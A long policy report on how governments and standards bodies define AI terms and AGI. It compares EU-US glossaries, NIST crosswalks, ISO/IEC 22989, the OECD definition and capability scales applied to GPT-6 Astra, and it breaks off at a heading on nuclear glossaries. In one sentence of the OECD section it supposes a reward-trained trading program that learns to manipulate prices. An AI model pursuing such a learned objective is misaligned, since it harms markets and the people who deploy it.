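The second edition came out at the council's sixth meeting, in Leuven, Belgium. Officials there saw it as a step towards more practical work. Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice president, expected the next stage to cover benchmarks, methodologies and closer regulation. Gaurav Pal, the head of an American technology company, hoped the two sides would eventually share one set of standards and compliance frameworks.

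The council has apparently not met since. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, noted that a meeting due by early 2025 had not taken place. It judged that Washington would most likely ignore the council without formally abolishing it. PISM counted AI terminology among the subjects on which the council had brought the two sides closer, but called the council's overall successes limited.

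Relations between the EU and the US then got worse. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the American attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials, and calls several promising areas of digital cooperation "currently non-starters". Scott also notes that the two sides' policies on AI and on children's online safety have been converging. The obstacle is a lack of trust, which a list of agreed terms does little to fix.

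A third edition therefore looks very unlikely for now. Anyone can still cite the 2024 definitions, but nobody is maintaining them, and the group that was supposed to return to the pending terms is gone. Since September 2026, American agencies have also been under orders to replace the term "artificial intelligence", which is in the document's title.

The parallel glossaries of the US-China dialogue have lasted better, and both teams added an entry as recently as January 2026. The US and Chinese governments trusted each other less to begin with, but a think tank and a university ran the work. The European and American experts worked for a council of ministers and depended on the ministers continuing to meet.

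### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that shows which terms in one document correspond to which terms in another. NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, from April 2024, does this for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, two sets of voluntary guidance. It lists the American and Japanese definitions side by side, so neither country has to change its own.

The table is most useful where it shows that one side doesn't define a term. For explainability, interpretability and privacy, the Japanese column reads "There is no definition". According to the resilience entry, the Japanese guidelines concentrate on security instead. The guidelines also include human-centric AI, education, fair competition and innovation, which NIST's framework doesn't define. An American company that assumed its NIST paperwork would satisfy a Japanese customer would learn from the table that it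 had left out fair competition.

Some definitions in the crosswalk also differ in kind. NIST describes safety as a property of a system, while the Japanese entry describes the duty of each business involved with AI not to harm the lives, bodies or property of the people concerned. If a hospital misuses a well-designed diagnostic tool, it has failed in that duty, but the tool may still be safe in NIST's sense.

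NIST's own column defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. NIST experts had helped write a different definition with the Europeans, which requires a system to cope with inputs it has not seen before. NIST had a part in publishing both definitions in April 2024, and the joint one did not replace the one it was already using. A vision system that works perfectly in daylight, the only condition its maker promised, is reliable under NIST's framework but may not be under the joint definition, because users might expect it to handle dusk.

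NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists similar tables for guidance from Singapore and South Korea and for several international standards. Anyone may apply to add a table, and NIST checks submissions for accuracy, but a listing doesn't mean that NIST endorses the other document. Comparing every pair among *n* frameworks would take *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tables, so twenty frameworks would need 190, or only 19 if each of the others were compared just with NIST's. But a Korean reader who uses NIST's terms to interpret a Singaporean document relies on two approximate matches.

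In September 2024, the two institutes followed the terminology table with NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, a longer comparison of concepts. The terminology table has no capability terms because a crosswalk can only connect terms already in the documents it compares, and these two documents deal with how to manage AI responsibly.

### How a standard spreads a definition

ISO and IEC, which write international technical standards, define capability terms in their main AI vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), usually called ISO/IEC 22989. Their members are national standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, so their membership is wider than the transatlantic council's. National bodies vote on drafts, and a draft can pass even if a few object. A country can therefore end up with an international definition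 it voted against, which would not happen in a negotiation where everyone has to sign.

The definition then spreads from the international standard to European and national ones. European standards bodies approved ISO/IEC 22989 in June 2023 "without any modification", according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The standards organizations of 34 countries then had to adopt it as a national standard by December 2023 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The 34 include Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Serbia, which are outside the EU. Slovenia's version is dated November 2023.

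A company can ignore the AI vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 unless a law, a contract or another standard refers to it. The vocabulary gains influence through such references, and it is expressly meant for use in developing other standards. An engineer who certifies a product under one of those standards may have to apply the vocabulary's definitions without having chosen them.

The first EU-US edition also took its definitions of model training, supervised learning and adaptive learning from a draft of the same standard. The 2024 edition replaced the entry for adaptive learning with one based on OECD wording.

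China's national AI vocabulary, GB/T 41867-2022, appeared three months after the ISO one. It defines an AI system as an engineered system that produces outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. This definition is very nearly a translation of the ISO entry. The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, so companies can choose whether to follow it.

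Chinese and American engineers thus have almost the same definition of an AI system, in two languages, without any diplomatic negotiation. But the parallel glossaries that experts wrote in 2024 did not use it. A definition that is standard among engineers can be little known among people who work on security.

Some governments' definitions of AI differ over whether it includes theories and methods. ISO/IEC 22989 might have helped them, because it defines "artificial intelligence" as the discipline of research and development and an "AI system" as the product. Two governments that wanted to keep military AI from armed groups could use "AI system" if they meant software, and add "artificial intelligence" if they also meant scientific papers.

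### AGI in the weaker sense

ISO/IEC 22989 defines narrow AI as a type of AI system "focused on defined tasks to address a specific problem" and general AI as one that "addresses a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". Each entry includes a note referring the reader to the other entry.

The entry for general AI in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 gives "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence" as synonyms. Under the standard, then, a system is AGI if it does many things reasonably well, and no comparison with a person is required. Any leading chatbot meets that definition, so a company that made one would have a good case for claiming it had built AGI as the standard defines it.

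A second note to the entry says that people often use AGI in a stronger sense, for systems that can perform all tasks that a human can. This sense is stricter than OpenAI's definition because it covers all human tasks, but looser because it doesn't require the system to outperform humans. The drafters still chose the weaker sense for the definition. They finished in 2022, before ChatGPT, when a system that did many different things satisfactorily still seemed remote, so the two senses may have seemed closer than they do now.

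The ISO standard has the same ambiguity in English as 通用人工智能, which can mean either general-purpose AI or AGI. A Chinese engineer can translate the ISO term "general AI" with those characters without changing its meaning. But an American official who later read "AGI" in a text based on the standard could wrongly assume it meant a machine as capable as a person.

The entries also leave some systems unclassified. A speech model that transcribes, translates and summarizes addresses more than one specific problem, but three related tasks are hardly a broad range. The entries don't provide a test for "satisfactory" either, so two laboratories could classify the same system differently.

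The EU-US terminology quoted a draft of the same standard several times, so the experts who wrote it must have known about these entries, but it still listed AGI as pending. Having a definition available was evidently not enough, since both governments would also have had to be willing to adopt it.

### Two agreed meanings of autonomy

ISO/IEC 22989 and the second EU-US edition differ more on autonomy than the Chinese and American glossaries do on many of their terms. The EU-US edition defines autonomy as a matter of degree, the level of a system's independence from human involvement. Under the ISO standard, a system is autonomous only if it can change its intended domain of use or its goal "without external intervention, control or oversight".

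A delivery robot that finds its own way around unexpected roadworks with nobody watching is highly autonomous by the EU-US definition. The ISO standard would call it automated rather than autonomous, because it can't decide to stop delivering parcels and do something else.

In talks on autonomous weapons, the ISO definition of autonomy would cover almost no weapons, since hardly any army wants a weapon that can change its own goal. The Pentagon's definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects its targets without an operator, covers many more. The ISO and transatlantic definitions were each agreed by experts from several countries, so "the agreed definition" of autonomy could mean either one.

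### Amending a standard

Standards bodies work slowly. The ISO/IEC 22989 vocabulary came out four months before ChatGPT and had no entry for large language models or generative AI. National bodies voted on a draft amendment to add them between 25 August and 17 November 2025. A catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date. If that holds, Europe's standard vocabulary will gain these terms more than four years after the release of ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people already use.

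The ISO/IEC draft catalogued in German as *Informationstechnik* (2025) defines a foundation model as an AI model that people can use for, or readily adapt to, "a wide range of tasks in one or more domains". A model that performs dozens of tasks in chemistry and nothing else would therefore be a foundation model under the draft, but it might lack the "significant generality" that the EU AI Act requires of a general-purpose model.

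The draft definition also omits how developers build the model. A note mentions that they typically train it on a large amount of data, by supervised or self-supervised learning. Leaving the method out of the definition makes it more durable than the European one, which mentions self-supervision and would need reinterpretation if developers found another method.

The draft adds no definition of frontier AI and leaves the entry for general AI unchanged. National bodies could still change that. Work on a second amendment began on 26 October 2025, before voting on the first had closed, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, an entry in the catalogue of the German standards body DIN.

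### The OECD definition in law

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, produced the definition that legislators have copied most, which is its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version covered a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD's members revised it in November 2023. The new text, which the second EU-US edition reproduces, covers a machine-based system that works out from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". The revision also added "content" to the list of outputs and a statement that systems differ in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment.

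Each change deals with a practical problem. A picture of a cat isn't obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, so a lawyer could have argued that an image generator fell outside the 2019 text. Removing "human-defined" matters for systems that learn their objectives. If a trading program trained on rewards learns to manipulate prices, that objective is implicit and no human defined it, but the revised definition plainly still covers the program.

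The EU used the revised wording, slightly rearranged, in the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, used it in its 2024 treaty on AI. California's SB 53 has a close variant. The United States Congress had earlier copied the 2019 text, including its reference to human-defined objectives, into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

The OECD's definition exists in law in two versions because statutes that had copied the old text stayed the same when the OECD revised it. Copying spreads a definition quickly, but each legislature would have to amend its own statute to adopt the revision. ISO/IEC 22989 also still refers to "human-defined objectives", as does the Chinese standard that follows it.

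The OECD definition of an AI system succeeded partly because it avoids the hardest question, which is how to distinguish levels of capability. It covers both a spam filter and the world's most advanced model, so a government can adopt it without taking a position on AGI or on where the frontier lies. For the same reason, it doesn't help negotiators single out the most capable systems. The OECD has left that to a separate set of capability indicators.

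### The International AI Safety Report and the United Nations

Scientists who advise governments also need shared terms. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has an advisory panel with members nominated by about thirty countries, including China. Both the 2026 edition and the previous one cover "general-purpose AI", a term the report uses for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The term lets experts who disagree about whether AGI is close, or even possible, discuss the same existing systems.

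The glossary in the report's January 2025 edition does include the other terms. It describes AGI as a potential future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks, and frontier AI as a name some people use for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Under these definitions, a current chatbot is general-purpose AI but not AGI, whereas it would count as AGI under a literal reading of the ISO entry.

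The choice works well in English, but a Chinese translator again has to deal with the double meaning of 通用人工智能.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and to summarize it every year. Its mandate doesn't include setting definitions, and it excludes military uses, which are the main subject of the Chinese and American glossaries. The panel could still influence how terms are used. The UN works in six official languages, including Chinese, so its translators will need standard translations of terms such as "frontier AI". Delegates may well adopt the translations they read in UN documents.

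### Which method suits which purpose

| | Speed | Legal force | Who takes part | Capability terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US terminology | Five months from roadmap to first edition | None | Experts chosen by two allies | Large language model; AGI left pending |
| NIST-Japan crosswalk | Fast, since nobody has to agree on new wording | None | Two government institutes | None |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Amendment expected in Europe over four years after ChatGPT | Voluntary, unless a law or contract refers to it | National standards bodies, including China's | Narrow AI and general AI |
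| OECD definition | Revised after four years | None until a legislature copies it | OECD members, without China | None |
| *International AI Safety Report* | New edition about once a year | None | Scientists, with advisers from about thirty countries | General-purpose AI, frontier AI and AGI |

How quickly a definition is agreed seems to depend mostly on how many parties have to accept the wording and what they risk by accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report* can define AGI because its definition commits no government to anything. The EU and US experts' definitions formally had no legal consequences either, but the experts worked for governments that were writing laws, and they did not define AGI.

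The ISO vocabulary has an advantage over the others for Washington and Beijing because standards bodies from both countries help write it, and it already has entries for narrow and general AI. An American organization, ANSI, runs the secretariat of the committee responsible for it, which could bother Chinese officials who think that defining a term confers power. But Chinese drafters closely followed the committee's definition of an AI system in their own national standard, so ANSI's role has not put off the engineers.

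The entry for general AI would still be a poor basis for an agreement about AGI, because the systems that worry both governments fall between the ISO definition and the stronger sense in the note. If the two governments promised to notify each other before deploying "general AI" as ISO defines it, they would have to send a message for every new chatbot. Under the stronger sense, they might never send one, because no system would perform every task that a human can, including physical work such as laying bricks.

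## Capability scales in place of a single definition of AGI

ISO/IEC 22989 sorts AI systems into narrow and general, with nothing in between. A capability scale instead has ordered levels, often with a separate rating for each ability. Two governments can then record that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at office work without deciding whether to call it AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind, a group around Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and the OECD have each published such a scale. The same model is rated differently on the three scales, but the reasons are easier to find than when one-line definitions conflict.

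### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, named a definition, a test or a threshold. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that AGI was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept, according to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

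Others disagreed about whether AGI had arrived. Google DeepMind said only that it was close, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accepts that AGI has arrived and complains that skeptics keep moving the threshold towards superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, with the first large language models.

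The disagreement over whether Astra is AGI is less about what it can do than about what the term requires. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes how many things a system can do from how well it does them, two questions that the term AGI combines. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth, while Walsh also requires human-level skill.

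### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) puts performance and generality on separate axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
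| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equals or slightly beats an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
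| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, a model is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English essays are compared with those of people fluent in English. Todd defends this choice in *Do we already have AGI?*, arguing that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not randomly selected people.

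A narrow AI system can rank higher on this scale than a general one. AlphaFold, which does one thing, is at Level 5, while the more general ChatGPT of 2023 was at Level 1. Negotiators who exempted "narrow AI" because they assume it is weak would exempt the best-performing systems in the table.

Existing definitions of AGI can also be placed on the scale. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to Level 4 and that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, to Level 2. A 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, which declared that AGI was already here, fits Level 1. Two officials who disagree about whether AGI exists may find that one means Level 1 and the other means Level 4.

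Autonomy has its own scale, from "no AI" to "AI as an agent". A laboratory could build a very capable general system and let people use it only as a tool, so a high capability level doesn't mean the system is allowed to act alone.

Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count towards generality or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100 percent, because people are inconsistent too. Without a set of tasks and a pass threshold, the levels are not an operational definition, and two careful officials could still rate the same model differently.

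The names of the levels also cause trouble. Morris and colleagues called current systems "Emerging AGI" and credited them with competence only on a subset of tasks. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, a paper from April 2026, reports that they saw these systems as "Competent" narrow AI rather than any level of genuine AGI. If researchers can misread the label, a minister who hears that a chatbot is "Emerging AGI" could easily think that AGI has arrived or is imminent. The label "Level 1 general" would be less likely to mislead.

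Google DeepMind revised the paper in September 2025, mainly to rename Level 4, previously called "Virtuoso". The entry for Competent AGI still read "not yet achieved".

### From levels to profiles

The laboratory went further in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose measuring a system in three steps:

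1. Testers give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private so that developers cannot train on them, and an independent third party audits both tasks and results.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Testers work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

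The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total score. A system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work.

The comparison group has changed since 2023, from skilled adults to adults in general. A model could prepare company tax returns better than 80 percent of people with a high school education, few of whom have ever seen one, and still be worse than the median accountant. So a model that beat the median adult on all ten faculties would not necessarily be Competent AGI on the 2023 scale, though someone writing a press release might well treat the two as equivalent.

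Much of the proposal can't be carried out yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), invited the public to help fill these gaps through a contest.

Levels are not strictly necessary either. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, a system's expected performance over all computable tasks. The usual formula is

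Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is how well system π does in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count most. This is a precise definition with no arbitrary cut-off points, but no general method exists for computing K, so negotiators couldn't use it to settle anything.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does produce a single number. Under its definition, an AI system is AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of "a well-educated adult". The standard is higher than that phrase suggests, because full marks require mastery of every tested ability, which is more than a college degree requires.

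The ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, divided among narrower skills. Mathematics, for example, gives two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. Graders add up the points, and a total of 100 percent counts as AGI.

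| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues published both totals in October 2025. The definition's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the newest official score appears to be for a model more than a year old. Anyone can grade a newer model by hand, since the definition describes tasks and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions, but two graders may disagree on the score.

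Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep new information, such as an address the user mentioned earlier that day. Neither model earned a point for it. A model with full marks everywhere else would still score 90 percent, although Hendrycks and colleagues say it would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. This is good advice, though headline writers will probably report only the total.

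### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025, after more than 50 experts had worked on them for five years. The nine scales cover language; vision; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking and metacognition; knowledge, learning and memory; handling of physical objects; and robotic intelligence. The experts also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the beta.

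Each scale has five levels. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Introducing OECD AI Capability Indicators* describes level 1 as very basic and level 5 as full human capacity. A short text describes what systems at each level can do "accurately and consistently", in the OECD's words. Experts compare evidence about current AI with these descriptions and choose the level that fits. In the June 2025 ratings, AI was at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

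The OECD describes capability levels in words because benchmark results mean little to people outside the field, and even researchers can't tell how those results relate to real work. It acknowledges that the upper levels often lack adequate benchmarks, so experts have to rely more on their own judgment at those levels, where a rating would matter most to a government worried about advanced AI.

OECD (2026), a paper on AI exposure, applies the scales by comparing the levels AI has reached with the levels each occupation needs. Office and administrative support had the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. The OECD doesn't present this as a forecast of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what companies choose to do. A labor ministry can use the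 results without taking a position on AGI.

In talks between states, a government can cite an intergovernmental scale without endorsing a foreign company's idea of intelligence or relying on a test written by the company being rated. A rating such as "level 3 in language" is also easier to translate into Chinese than "AGI", because the number stays the same. The description of level 3 still needs translating, but translators can do that once, carefully, instead of in the middle of a meeting.

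China is not a member of the OECD, so the OECD's capability indicators would suit talks between the United States and the European Union better than talks between the United States and China.

### One model on three scales

GPT-6 Astra is a good test case because its results are so uneven. AGI Society lists its scores as 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of very hard mathematics, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which covers complex professional tasks. Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) describes as closer to real office work.

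Astra is clearly general and at least Level 1 on the Levels of AGI scale. For Level 2 it would have to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and these percentages don't show whether it does. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench would be competent if the median office worker scored 30 percent, but not if the worker scored 80. One test does include a human comparison, which provides strong evidence about one kind of task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels in a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles.

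Astra would almost certainly fall short of AGI on the psychometric scale, which requires full marks in everything. Huxiu reports that the model invents useful notation in an unfamiliar environment but discards it and can't build on it in the next task. If it still scores zero for long-term memory storage, its total can't exceed 90 percent.

The OECD rates the state of AI rather than individual products, but one can apply its descriptions to Astra. The requirement to perform "consistently" would lower Astra's ratings. According to Huxiu, Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 percent success rate, but only about 70 minutes at 80 percent. A model without a robot would also rate low on physical manipulation.

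| | Compared with | Likely verdict on Astra | What the verdict turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults | Level 1, arguably Level 2 | Which tasks count |
| Psychometric score | A well-educated adult | Below 100 percent, so not AGI | Long-term memory |
| OECD indicators | The range of human abilities | A separate level for each ability | Consistency and physical skills |

Two results from November 2026 would widen the gap between these ratings. On 17 November the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Three days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI,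 Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Nobody had proved the hypothesis in more than 160 years, so the result supports a Level 5 rating for Claude in at least one narrow part of mathematics, even though Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. The result would not raise a psychometric score, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025. It would help Claude's rating on the OECD's problem-solving scale only if Claude can do such work consistently.

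In Epoch AI's results, the updated Astra, GPT-6.2, averaged 65 percent against the group's standard, which is evidence against rating it at Level 2. This evidence is not decisive, because an employer's standard may be higher than what the median skilled adult achieves. The results hardly affect the psychometric score, which leaves out specialized job skills, but they would probably lower an OECD rating, because the OECD levels describe dependable performance.

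Officials would also need to avoid crediting one model with another's work. Alpöge worked with Claude, so the proof is not evidence of what Astra can do. AGI Society makes the same point about a proposed proof in fluid dynamics, which came from an internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra.

A model's score can depend on the software used to test it. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with standard software that lets a model keep notes, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use. They admit that this is a bit like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Either choice is defensible, but a rating should state which one the testers made, because two governments could otherwise report scores 37 points apart for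 the same model without explaining the difference.

### A rule for judging AGI claims

Aguilera Briones argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) that nobody can properly rule on whether AGI has arrived until people agree on which definition applies and who may decide that. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what conditions, and more evidence about capabilities won't settle those choices.

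The proposed procedure examines definitions before anyone applies them to a system. It uses five criteria to rate how well a definition would serve as a basis for public rulings. An audit then records who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise it.

Aguilera Briones tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on the kind of definition:

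- Definitions based on task performance supported the claim.
- The Levels of AGI, the psychometric score, and definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not.
- Economic definitions gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers.
- A skeptical position, which treats the term as empty, refused to give a yes or no.

The claim's comparison to a well-educated adult comes from the psychometric definition, but the claim omits that definition's requirement that an AI system match the adult on everything. A negotiator who hears such a claim should ask for the whole definition.

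The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is now outdated. The conclusion about learning efficiency relied on ARC-AGI puzzles, on which the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24 percent. Astra has since scored close to the maximum on a newer version, although ARC Prize warns that this alone does not prove AGI. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so no one else has tested the procedure.

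Microsoft and OpenAI tried something similar in October 2025, when they agreed that an independent expert panel would have to confirm any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue sharing with Microsoft. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) reports that in April 2026, before the panel had anything to decide, the companies replaced this arrangement with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue sharing and 2032 for Microsoft's license. They did so even though they had a definition of AGI and a procedure for confirming it.

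Governments could similarly avoid the term "AGI" by naming the capability that worries them. Hendrycks and colleagues define "pandemic AI", which can design and produce dangerous new pathogens, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Either could arrive before or after AGI. A test of hacking ability would therefore suit an agreement about cyberattacks better than a general scale, on which an AI that excels at hacking but has no long-term memory may score low.

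### Objections to the scales

GPT-5's score of 57 percent looks like a measurement, but it partly reflects a value judgment. It gives all ten abilities equal weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge is only one reasonable choice. If long-term memory storage counted for 20 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 51 percent. Leaving storage out would raise its score to about 63 percent. The examples are also specific to English, so a model trained mainly in Chinese could lose points for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

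The choice of abilities can also favor a country. Two of the OECD's nine scales concern robots and physical manipulation. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude these abilities, and Morris and colleagues don't require them. A country that was ahead in robotics but behind in chatbots would prefer the OECD's list.

Defenders of capability scales can reply that a yes-or-no definition depends on the same judgments but makes them harder to see. When a scale's weights are published, an opponent can change them and recalculate, as above. This reply works well for the psychometric score but much less well for the Levels of AGI, because nobody has specified the tasks.

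Tests also become less useful once models reach the top score. According to Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?*, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6, scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. Some of the difference may come from the software around the model, but even 62.7 percent would be far above GPT-5.6's score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model reached the maximum score on three benchmarks. An agreement that used one of them to define its top capability level would have been out of date on the day Astra launched.

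Morris and colleagues anticipated this and wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. The OECD's verbal descriptions and the task descriptions of Hendrycks and colleagues should last longer than any set of questions. But a changing test would be awkward in an agreement between states, because new questions could put a country's model over a threshold even if the model hadn't changed. Negotiators would probably have to fix a version and a date for revising it, and accept that it will be somewhat out of date before then.

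The hardest objection to answer is that governments may refuse tests designed by foreign companies. Huxiu notes that Chinese developers had no part in setting the current definitions of AGI. The psychometric definition has many authors, including some in Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, but none at an institution in mainland China. Aguilera Briones calls what such countries lack "definitional sovereignty", the institutional capacity to contest, certify and revise foreign categories. Private test questions make the problem worse because somebody has to hold them, and neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to send its best model to the other's laboratory to answer questions its own experts have never seen.

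Burnell and colleagues propose an independent auditor, which would help if both governments trusted the same one. It may be more realistic to agree on the descriptions of the levels and let each country write its own tests. American and Chinese experts could then rate the same publicly available models and compare results, much as the Brookings and Tsinghua teams compared definitions. If the Americans put a DeepSeek model at level 3 for problem solving and the Chinese put it at level 4, each side could ask to see the tasks the other had used.

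## What nuclear and cyber glossaries achieved

American and Chinese experts who compared their ratings of AI models would be repeating something rival states have already tried with nuclear and cyber terms. Between 2006 and 2021, scientists and officials finished two nuclear glossaries, one of them in two editions, and an American-Russian list of cyber terms. It is hard to find a treaty, promise or military practice that changed because of them.

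### A thousand nuclear terms in English and Chinese

The US National Academy of Sciences and a group of Chinese arms control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years when they wrote the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*. According to its preface, they had interpreters and bilingual members but often found that the two sides understood the same term differently. They took up the idea in April 2006, met in Beijing that September and again in March 2007, settled the text in November and published it in April 2008.

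The Chinese scientists drafted the initial list, and the finished book has about 1,000 terms. The two groups sorted them by the kind of problem each one posed:

- Most terms needed only a translation, because nobody was likely to misunderstand them.
- Some had one meaning in one language but several possible equivalents in the other. For these, the groups wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages.
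- Others had several meanings even within one language, for example a military and a diplomatic one. The groups often agreed on a translation but printed the different interpretations.

AI terms could go into the same categories. "Training data" needs only a translation, 通用人工智能 has two English equivalents, and "AGI" has several meanings even in English. A team using this method would print the competing meanings of "AGI" instead of looking for a single definition.

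The scientists took definitions from existing sources where they could, preferring international documents, then government ones, then those of reputable organizations. According to the National Academies, the plan was to define only about 100 of the 1,000 terms, so most of the book is a bilingual word list. Its index includes "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "no-first-use of nuclear weapons", along with "nuclear blackmail" and "hegemonism", both common in Chinese political writing. The scientists could easily include such terms because listing them didn't commit any government to anything.

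The National Academies credit this work with leading to the later glossary by five governments, but the evidence is mixed. *The P5 Process* (Hoell, 2019) reports that an official who worked on the later glossary said the governments had discussed some terms from the US-Chinese book, but could not say whether any were included. Other officials traced the idea to treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The scientists planned to review their glossary's impact a year after publication. The National Academies' summary of the project mentions such reviews but gives no findings.

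### Five governments, 227 terms

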